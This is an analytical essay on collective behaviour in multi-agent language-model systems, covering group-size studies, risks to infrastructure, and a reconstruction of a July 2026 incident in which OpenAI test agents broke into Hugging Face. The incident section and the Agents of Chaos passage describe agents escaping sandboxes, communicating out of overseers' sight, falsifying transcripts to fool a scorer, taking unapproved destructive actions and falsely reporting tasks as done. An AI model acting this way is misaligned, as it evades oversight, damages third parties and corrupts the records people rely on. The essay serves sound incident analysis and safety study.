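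The most systematic evidence on whether tests carry over concerns the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) varied this number while keeping the model and the task the same.

The agents played the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's choice. It keeps a record of its last five interactions but has no information about the wider population, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group. Even so, the population usually ends up using one word.

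The researchers tested four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) on eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning. Each population consisted of copies of one model. For each pair, they measured which word an agent preferred before it had interacted with other agents. They then compared this preference with the share of 1,000 runs in which a population of 24 agents settled on each word.

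Interaction sometimes amplified an existing bias. Llama and GPT-4o agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed populations that chose "Mexican" more often than expected from the agents' individual preference. Interaction also created a bias in agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African", whose populations favoured "African". It could also reverse a bias, as when agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay".

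An agent can start out neutral and still respond unevenly to later interactions. For example, it might switch to one word after a single failure but need two failures to switch to the other. A test of the agent's first choice would not detect this difference, which could shift the whole population over many interactions. The standard mathematical model of the naming game, which gives each agent a fixed bias, produces amplification but neither of the other two effects.

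The direction of the bias also depended on the model. Agents built on each of the four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". A regulator therefore couldn't assume that two models with the same score on a test of individual agents would behave alike in groups.

Flint and colleagues then changed the population size. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was about 60% for three agents, 72% for ten, 98% for 100 and effectively 100% for 1,000. Across models and word pairs, outcomes became more predictable as populations grew, until every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. This took only two agents when Llama populations chose between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 when Qwen populations chose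 between "Black" and "White".

Population size could also change which word won. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more. A tester who used four agents would have correctly concluded that the group shared its members' preference, while one who used 24 would have correctly concluded the opposite.

In an article for City St George's, University of London, Quadir quotes the study's senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, who says that "testing a single group size is not enough either" and recommends testing across the whole range of sizes. A test certificate should therefore state the group sizes it covers, and a firm that expands from ten agents to 1,000 should have to test again. Even tests across a wide range of sizes can miss a change like the one at six agents, because nobody knows in advance where it will occur. A sensible tester would try many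 small group sizes, where adding one agent makes a large proportional difference, and space the larger sizes more widely.

Size effects are sometimes more regular. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500, measuring how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion given the balance of opinion in the group. The same type of curve fitted the results at every size. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. For a task like this, tests on 50 agents are a reasonable guide to how 500 will behave, though we know this only from testing both sizes.

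### Predicting a group from its members

Flint and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence against the second premise. Above a critical population size, their simulations matched the prediction of a fairly simple equation.

An agent that remembers up to five interactions, each with two possible words from itself and two from its partner, can have 1,365 different memories. For each of these, the researchers extracted the probability that the model would choose each word. This gave them a complete table of one agent's behaviour, which they could use in simulations instead of calling the model every time. The table also supplied the numbers for the equation:

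dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents that have memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term represents agents that lose memory k when they interact, and the double sum represents agents that acquire it. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j when any agent can meet any other.

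This is called a mean-field equation because it replaces the individual encounters in a population with their average. One chance match can decide which word everyone uses in a group of three, but in a group of 10,000 such accidents largely cancel out, and the average describes what happens very well. The equation has no random element, so the same starting fractions always lead to the same result.

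The equation also explained some exceptions. Large Llama populations did not reach full agreement on "less" and "more". According to the equation, both states of full agreement are unstable for that pair, so a population that comes close to either one moves away again.

So for this game, testing one agent with every possible memory, and knowing the rule for who meets whom, is enough to predict what a large group will do. This undermines any claim that collective behaviour is unpredictable in principle. In practice, such testing becomes difficult as memory grows. If the agents remembered ten interactions instead of five, there would be about 1.4 million possible memories. A working agent that keeps thousands of words of free text has far too many to list, so a tester would have to find a summary that preserves everything relevant to the agent's decisions.

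Flint and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their study. Every population contained copies of a single model, any agent could meet any other, and the task had two options and no real-world context. When agents could add short justifications in natural language, the bias still grew with population size, but the researchers say more testing is needed to find out whether reversals also occur in that version. "Misalignment" in the title means only that the group's choice departs from its members' initial preferences, and the study doesn't show that any of the outcomes would harm anyone.

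Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, dropped the assumption that any agent can meet any other. They placed 1,000 agents in simulated social networks and studied how political posts spread. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post and decided whether to share it too. To measure how a single agent responds, they asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post.

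The proportion of an agent's contacts who had shared a post was not enough to predict whether the agent would share it. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent would share it was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that took the number of contacts into account closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post began to spread through most of the network. Predictions that used only the proportion were wrong, especially on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. For three of the posts, they usually underestimated how hard it was to start a large cascade. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they failed to predict a sudden cascade.

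This result supports both sides. Collective behaviour was predictable from tests of one agent, but only because the researchers had measured the right thing. Baumann and Starnini show that a tester who leaves something out cannot tell from the network's structure alone how large the error will be. They also point out that success was to be expected in their setup, since the agents had no memory and could respond only to the prompt. All the agents ran on one small model.

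How a test presents other agents may also matter. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far 15 models moved towards the opinion of a single neighbour and towards that of a group. Models that were more easily swayed by one neighbour tended to be less easily swayed by a group (rank correlation −0.48), but with only 15 models this could be a coincidence (p = 0.07). If the pattern is real, a test on pairs could rank models in roughly the wrong order for use in larger groups.

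Researchers can also start from observations of groups. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated over 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. The agents had different personas or expertise, and the researchers labelled some of their connections as friendly and others as unfriendly. They then adapted the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In their version, each agent's chance of holding an opinion depends on its own leaning and on pressure from the agents connected to it.

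Once the researchers had fitted this model to observed changes of opinion, it predicted agents' answers to new questions from their initial opinions alone, and did so better than the standard alternatives. It also worked on types of network it had not been fitted to. In groups built on two of the four language models, the initial majority weakened or lost in 11–12% of cases, so accurate prediction required more than assuming that the majority would win. These communities were much more varied than the populations in the naming game. Still, the agents only had to choose between two answers, and the researchers needed many records of similar groups before they could predict a new one.

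Together, these studies make the second premise hard to defend in its general form. Researchers can accurately predict how some groups of agents behave, and can often tell which of two arrangements is riskier. But no published method comes close to certifying a mixed group of agents that use tools, remember a great deal and take open-ended actions. Approval in advance would require such certification if it depended on the behaviour of the whole group.

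To make even rough predictions, a regulator would need to know how each agent responds, how many agents there are and which of them interact. In the singular setting, one firm has most of this information and a regulator could demand it. In the federated setting, the marketplace may know how many pricing agents it has admitted, but only the retailers know how those agents work. In the open setting, nobody has a reliable count of the agents, so a tester can't know which group size to test.

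## Agents built into systems that society relies on

Nobody can certify a group of agents, and this matters more when the group's failure would disrupt essential services. Agents that mishandle payments could leave a town unable to buy food, which is far more serious than an evening spoiled by a mishandled restaurant booking.

The argument's third premise is that agents are entering systems society relies on. A list of deployments is not enough to establish this, because an agent can use a system without the system relying on the agent. If a shopper's agent fails to complete a purchase through Mastercard's Agent Pay, the shopper can pay by card. But if a bank lets an agent decide which payments to block as fraud, every customer relies on that agent, whether or not they know about it.

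### Three tests for social infrastructure

A system is social infrastructure if many people depend on it, most of that dependence is unrecorded, and nobody can switch it off cheaply.

A payment system meets all three tests. Its operator knows which banks and shops have joined, but not which shops have stopped taking cash or which families would miss their rent if wages arrived two days late. The harm from an outage grows within hours.

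A power grid is even harder to do without, although its records are better. The operator knows every large power station, and the companies that sell electricity have an account for each customer. But these accounts don't show that the battery in a phone mast lasts four hours, or that a district's water pumps receive their control signals through that mast.

Whether a chatbot qualifies depends on what people use it for. A chatbot that a hundred million people ask for recipes would still fail the tests if they could easily use another or buy a cookbook. If a benefits office closes its telephone line and accepts claims only through a chatbot, that chatbot becomes infrastructure for the claimants, even if there are only a few thousand of them. Chatbots from ten different companies may not be real substitutes for one another, because they could all run on one provider's model and stop working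 at the same time.

Agents can become hard to switch off without anyone deciding that they should. Telstra, for example, can switch off the agents in its network-repair trial with little disruption as long as its engineers can still do the job by hand. After several years without practice, the engineers might not be able to, and no contract or software update would show when they had lost the skill.

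The test about records needs care, because if social infrastructure is defined as poorly understood, the conclusion that nobody understands it is circular. A system would be just as vital to the people who depend on it if its operator had a complete list of them. Missing records make the effects of a failure harder to foresee, but whether records are missing has to be checked in each case, and better record-keeping can change the answer.

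### Why the first full test might be a failure

The argument that agents create poorly understood risks in these systems has four steps.

1. Agents become part of something that others depend on.
2. Nobody maps the dependence.
3. Experiments on the whole system would be unsafe.
4. So the first test of how the agents behave together is a failure.

Several works supply parts of this argument, though none of them sets it out in exactly this form.

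In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, study risks that could affect a large part of society. Their opening example is a decentralised power grid run by AI, in which one mistake leads to a widespread blackout. A longer scenario about a smart grid shows four patterns: trading agents herd, agents tacitly collude in the energy market, a mixture of different agents makes the market chaotic, and agents develop their own ways of communicating.

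Herding could destabilise a grid even if every agent worked as designed. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 homes each have a battery and an agent that charges it when electricity is cheap. At two in the afternoon the price drops, and every agent starts charging at 5 kilowatts. One home doing this would help the grid by using spare power, but 100,000 homes add 500 megawatts of demand, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The price jumps, all the agents stop, demand collapses and the price drops again.

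The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in a 2025 essay that interactions between agents, digital services and physical systems would create interdependencies that are hard to understand, making it harder to predict how the effects of a cyberattack would spread. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked who could audit agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, and feared that once one or two hundred of them were linked, "no one would know what was going on".

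Mapping where a system depends on agents is much easier than predicting how those agents will behave. A regulator could require each bank to list the agents that can block or release payments, the model each one uses, and what staff would do without that agent. The bank could compile this list without knowing how the agents would behave in a crisis. Mapping dependence across several organisations is harder, because a bank may not know which model its suppliers' agents use.

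The case against experimenting on a whole system is mostly common sense. Nobody would cut off a country's electricity to find out how its agents respond. The more difficult question is why smaller experiments aren't an adequate substitute, and Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, help to answer it. They describe a group of n agents that learn from one another with two equations:

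hᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = fᵢ(eᵢ,ₜ₊₁ , dᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

(d₁,ₜ₊₁ , … , dₙ,ₜ₊₁) = φₜ(h₁,ₜ , … , hₙ,ₜ)

Here hᵢ,ₜ is the internal state of agent i at time t, eᵢ,ₜ is what it observes in its environment, and dᵢ,ₜ is what it receives from the other agents. The function fᵢ describes how the agent updates its state, and φₜ describes the exchange between agents, taking every agent's state as input.

Suppose a tester changes agent 1. The change can alter what all the other agents receive through φ at the next step, and therefore their states. One step later, it can alter what agent 1 receives from them. In a typical drug trial, untreated patients show what would have happened without the drug. The agents that the tester left alone can't provide that comparison, because they have been receiving messages from the agent that changed. Statisticians call this interference. Ferrarotti and colleagues, who describe large systems of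 interacting agents as potential "black boxes within black boxes", argue that interference makes causal inference significantly harder in such groups.

The word "interactionist" comes from a long debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends more on their character or their situation. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that researchers must study both in language-model agents, because training gives the agents a great deal of knowledge about social behaviour before they interact. They propose research that combines a theory of this interaction with causal inference, information theory and a new sociology of machines, but they don't test any agents. They also describe possible benefits, such as groups that solve problems for which no single agent has all the information.

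A grid operator could still run limited tests before connecting all 100,000 batteries. It could run the agents alongside the existing system and record their decisions without carrying them out. Adding up those decisions would show the first surge in demand, but not how the agents would respond once that surge had moved the price. Alternatively, the operator could connect 1,000 homes first. This trial would include the agents' effects on one another, but 1,000 batteries draw only 5 megawatts, too little to move the price on a large grid. A trial on a small island with its own grid would be better, because 1,000 batteries could move the price there.

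Partial tests exist, and early failures may be small enough to learn from without much harm, so it is too strong to conclude that the first test is a failure. It is more defensible to say that no trial reproduces everything that matters in full operation, so some interactions will occur for the first time when people already depend on the system. The agents in a trial may also all come from one developer. According to SIPRI, no framework in 2025 required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents would interact with those of other companies. SIPRI proposed neutral test environments for this purpose, which could reveal some problems but would still be smaller than the real systems.

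The conclusion is too optimistic in assuming that somebody will notice the failure. Darius and colleagues also consider slow damage, such as on social media, where media, ranking algorithms and public opinion interact to increase polarisation. Their second detailed scenario concerns implicit social scoring in social welfare. If agents in a benefits system gradually began treating some claimants worse than others, there might be no outage or crash to prompt an investigation.

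### Automated interaction in financial markets

The best evidence that interactions between automated systems can disrupt important infrastructure is the flash crash of 2010, which predates language-model agents. The United States stock market plunged for about 15 minutes. SIPRI reports that escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. That figure greatly overstates the lasting loss, because prices recovered most of the fall the same day. The crash shows that such interactions can disrupt a real market, but the trading programs were much simpler than today's agents, so it doesn't show how likely language-model agents are to cause similar disruption.

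A simple model shows how agents might amplify a fall in prices. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2%, and every fall of 1% leads agents to sell enough to lower prices by a further k%. The initial fall causes another of 2k%, which causes another of 2k²%, and so on. If k is less than 1, these add up to:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

The initial 2% fall grows to 4% when k is 0.5, 20% when k is 0.9, and 40% when k is 0.95. If k is 1 or more, prices keep falling until something else stops them, such as a market-wide halt or buyers who think shares have become cheap.

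Each firm may know how its own agent responds to falling prices and correctly conclude that the agent's sales hardly affect the market. But k depends on the responses of all the agents. A regulator who overlooked a few agents and estimated k at 0.9 when it was 0.95 would expect only half the actual fall in prices. Agents built on the same model could make k larger, because they may interpret bad news the same way and sell at the same time.

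Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026) introduces a video in which Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines how regulators can promote innovation and keep the financial system stable as AI becomes more autonomous. It mentions oversight and systemic risk as important questions. Central bankers' concern is a good reason to collect data on how trading agents respond to stress, but it isn't evidence of whether k is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

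### Live agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied language-model agents in realistic conditions that did not involve important infrastructure. In February 2026 they gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents could also message people and one another on Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

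In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the related email, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked her twice to confirm. Ash's owner had not approved any of this, but Ash reset the account. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

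If a business had been handling its orders through that mailbox, a stranger's request would have harmed its customers. However, Ash's mistake isn't an emergent failure in the sense used earlier, because a tester could have found it by testing Ash alone with a persistent stranger and a task it lacked the right tool for.

Other findings in *Agents of Chaos* matter more for systems of many agents. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A false report can cause damage far from its source if another agent or a human operator acts on it. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so a list of what each agent does could go out of date without any change by the agent's owner.

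Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist, which takes only one clear example, and did not estimate how often they occur. Their setup also made failures more likely than in a careful deployment. They put no restrictions on the agents' use of tools, and they deliberately ignored advice from the makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly.

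People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted, so they were less independent than the study's title might suggest. A simple instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. These difficulties suggest that such agents weren't ready to run anything important in early 2026. But companies may deploy agents before they are ready, and people would have more reason to depend on agents that were more reliable.

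### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they had relevant knowledge of, and 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

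For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no additional AI-specific measures, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic and cost-effective ones. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a collapse of infrastructure across several countries.

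With such measures in place, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks in the study and above 10% for five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average was between 5% and 10%. Without the measures, multi-agent risks were also outside the five most severe, which included dangerous AI capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power.

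An average can hide a lot of disagreement. A panel averages 7% if everyone says 7%, but also if a quarter of its members say 25% and the rest say 1%. Across the whole study, experts agreed fairly well about the middle of the range but disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, so the estimates for the worst outcomes are the least reliable.

The experts' probabilities may also be too high. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. By SIPRI's figure, the flash crash cost ten times the scale's threshold for a financial catastrophe, although most people would hesitate to call it one. Experts who counted such temporary losses would have given higher probabilities than those who didn't. The category of multi-agent risks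 is also broad, so a high rating may not reflect concern about infrastructure in particular.

The written comments show more clearly what the experts disagreed about. One expert described multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks, and thought that people could deal with them through transparency and proper controls on deployed systems. Another expected society to depend on agents so heavily that nobody could "just turn it off" to diagnose a problem. The two could agree about how today's agents behave and still disagree about whether people will keep a workable alternative to them. More evidence might eventually settle that disagreement. The researchers also describe a disagreement about whether the companies that supply computing power and data should bear responsibility for multi-agent risks. Evidence would not resolve this one, because it depends on how much weight one gives to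 distant causes.

### Two objections

Sceptics can fairly say that this danger is still mostly hypothetical. The blackout that Darius and colleagues describe is a scenario, and the failures that Shapira and colleagues observed happened on machines set aside for the study. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is populations of agents capturing shared infrastructure, but they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from outside, and the service, which many developers use, did not depend on them.

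SIPRI argues that safety measures are best introduced early in a technology's development, since adding them later is often costly and cumbersome. The essay does not estimate these costs, and early rules may also address the wrong problem. Its reasoning is most convincing for cheap measures. Banks that record where agents can affect payments and practise working without them will have wasted little if the agents never become important. A ban on agents throughout the financial system would need much stronger evidence.

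The other objection is that people built and governed older infrastructures without fully understanding them either. Engineers linked regional power grids long before anyone could simulate every possible failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public is vulnerable to failures in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to act. The researchers describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent", a criticism of present institutions that doesn't prove such mechanisms can't work.

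Grid operators commonly plan for the power to stay on after the loss of any one major component, so they don't need to predict which one will fail. This approach works best when components fail separately and operators know how the rest will respond. Agents that share a model may fail together, so preparing for the loss of one is not enough. Their behaviour may also change overnight if a company replaces the model behind them, whereas an electrical transformer will respond to an overload tomorrow much as it does today. Operators could adapt by planning for all the agents that share a model to fail at once, and by testing again after each replacement. This would cost more, but it wouldn't require them to predict everything the agents might do.

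The objection therefore refutes the view that a system must be fully understood before it can be governed. Its strength also depends on the fact that people came to understand the older systems partly through accidents. After a plane crash or a blackout, investigators could usually work out what had happened, and engineers could then change the design. People can learn from the failures of interacting agents in the same way only if investigators can reconstruct those failures.

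## Reconstructing a collective failure: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can reconstruct when they have unusually good records. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be closed off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. Detailed accounts of what the agents had done followed about five weeks later, but those accounts still differ on why they did it.

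### From the first warnings to the reports

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages, asking for the file. Other agents soon did the same, and the notes became a message board.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another on the server, and some reach the internet |
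| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents puts the server out of action; OpenAI replaces it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents, and says so publicly the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

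OpenAI had important evidence well before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to agents using the server to communicate, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders still did not appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff needed no theory of collective behaviour to notice that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but no one at OpenAI both understood what this meant and had the authority to stop the test.

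### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face quickly worked out what had happened on its own systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, the company explained that it had used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The company could describe the intruder's route in some detail, but it did not know which model powered the agents.

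*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered these from a code sandbox the attacker had used and matched them to its own logs. OpenAI had come forward by then, but the timeline still refers to "an autonomous AI agent" in a passage reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian). To a company under attack, a thousand commands can look much the same whether one agent sent them all or a thousand agents sent one each.

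The two companies found the connection partly by luck. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attack at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face, but the staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request to cancel the credentials.

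Principal attribution, here establishing whose agents they were, therefore came from comparing two sets of records. It was fast once the companies talked, but it depended on OpenAI investigating its own alert and then contacting the victim.

### What the investigators could count

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what one agent did and its chain of thought, the text a model generates while working out what to do.

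About 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators also followed the group over time and found that, of 533 agents already using the board, over 90% joined the attack, many of them soon after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. This measurement of collective behaviour could not be made from any single transcript.

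Two findings support the broad picture. The investigators looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The timing also fits Hugging Face's separate records. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on 11 July, the day message traffic peaked.

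The details of the reconstruction depended heavily on which transcripts the investigators could read. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they took the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of some project. On the third visit they had a larger set and realised that it was usually the name of an agent, one of the group's main coordinators, which had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, its report would have contained this error.

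At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect an external process but don't know what it was, so we can't tell how much further the attack would have gone. The investigators also found it hard to say how much of the agents' coordination had helped them and how much had been a distraction.

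The two reports of 26 August also disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says that they wanted solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. In their reasoning, however, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

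Both motives were clearly common, but the evidence for this ranking of them is fairly weak. A language model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

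### Altered transcripts and an analyst that took part

The agents reasoned as if a scorer would read their transcripts, and many of them therefore tried to falsify these records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts, or at least 96 of them. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST", so the figure does not mean that 7% of the evidence was false. However, their search missed some alterations that they knew about from other evidence, and skilful forgeries would be harder to find, so the true share of altered transcripts is probably somewhat higher.

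OpenAI stated in its report that none of the tampering its staff observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI was describing different runs, or its graders and monitors use different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

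The investigators' reliance on AI to read the evidence is a bigger problem. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they acknowledge that they might not have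 noticed if it had lied.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. The message count comes largely from searches for fixed text patterns, which anyone with the data could repeat, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on a model's judgement, which may have been too lenient. Hugging Face's analysis used a model that had played no part in the attack. Having an unrelated model review a sample of OpenAI's transcripts would be a useful check.

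### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The investigation did not cover the incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The agents' interaction continued after the period examined. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

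OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld some figures, such as how often the sandboxes reset. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

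Outside critics have focused on OpenAI rather than the investigators. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report gives few dates and omits the agents' exact prompt. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security advisers see significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and think that broader questions about standards and controls remain unanswered. The investigators could not settle those questions because they could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

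The investigators themselves give the most specific reasons to doubt the investigation's independence. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's work also depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims.

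The investigators used their free access for the investigation, so it is less of a concern than OpenAI's control over access. A company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate with the next. Still, the investigators complained that their first datasets were incomplete and got better ones, and they published a view of the agents' motives that contradicts OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have dictated their conclusions, but it decided what they could examine.

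### One agent, one model or one firm

Working out which agent caused the incident is harder than establishing whose agents they were, because several made important contributions. The agent that started the main message board also prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials. Agent 38148c found working credentials and later discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on that server.

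Removing any one of them probably would not have prevented the attack. An earlier message board had been active for about five hours before the main one appeared, and two agents independently gained full control of the machines that ran their sandboxes. With so many agents working on the same problems, another agent might well have made each discovery a little later. No one can test this by replaying the attack without 38148c, because OpenAI has locked away the main model, even from its own researchers.

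The choice of model seems to explain only part of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI says primarily drove the incident. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one of them reproduced the break-in using the same method. A model's behaviour also depends on how a company runs it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the software and instructions from its public products.

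OpenAI's own choices explain much more:

- It trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and in some training runs it unintentionally rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.
- It ran exercises that included 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.
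- It gave some agents far more time to reason than its public products allow, and those agents were more likely to join the board.
- It switched off safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities, and let agents share a server through which they could communicate.
- It resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the previous server.

These explanations are more practical than naming a decisive agent, because OpenAI can repeat the tests with solvable exercises, less time or no shared server and see what changes, even if it has to use other models. They are incomplete, because the attack also needed flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in Artifactory, as well as credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. But OpenAI had many opportunities to prevent the attack without knowing which agent would make which discovery, so the fact that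 no single model explains the outcome does little to excuse the firm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a systemic failure of both alignment and security. Who should pay for the damage is a separate question.

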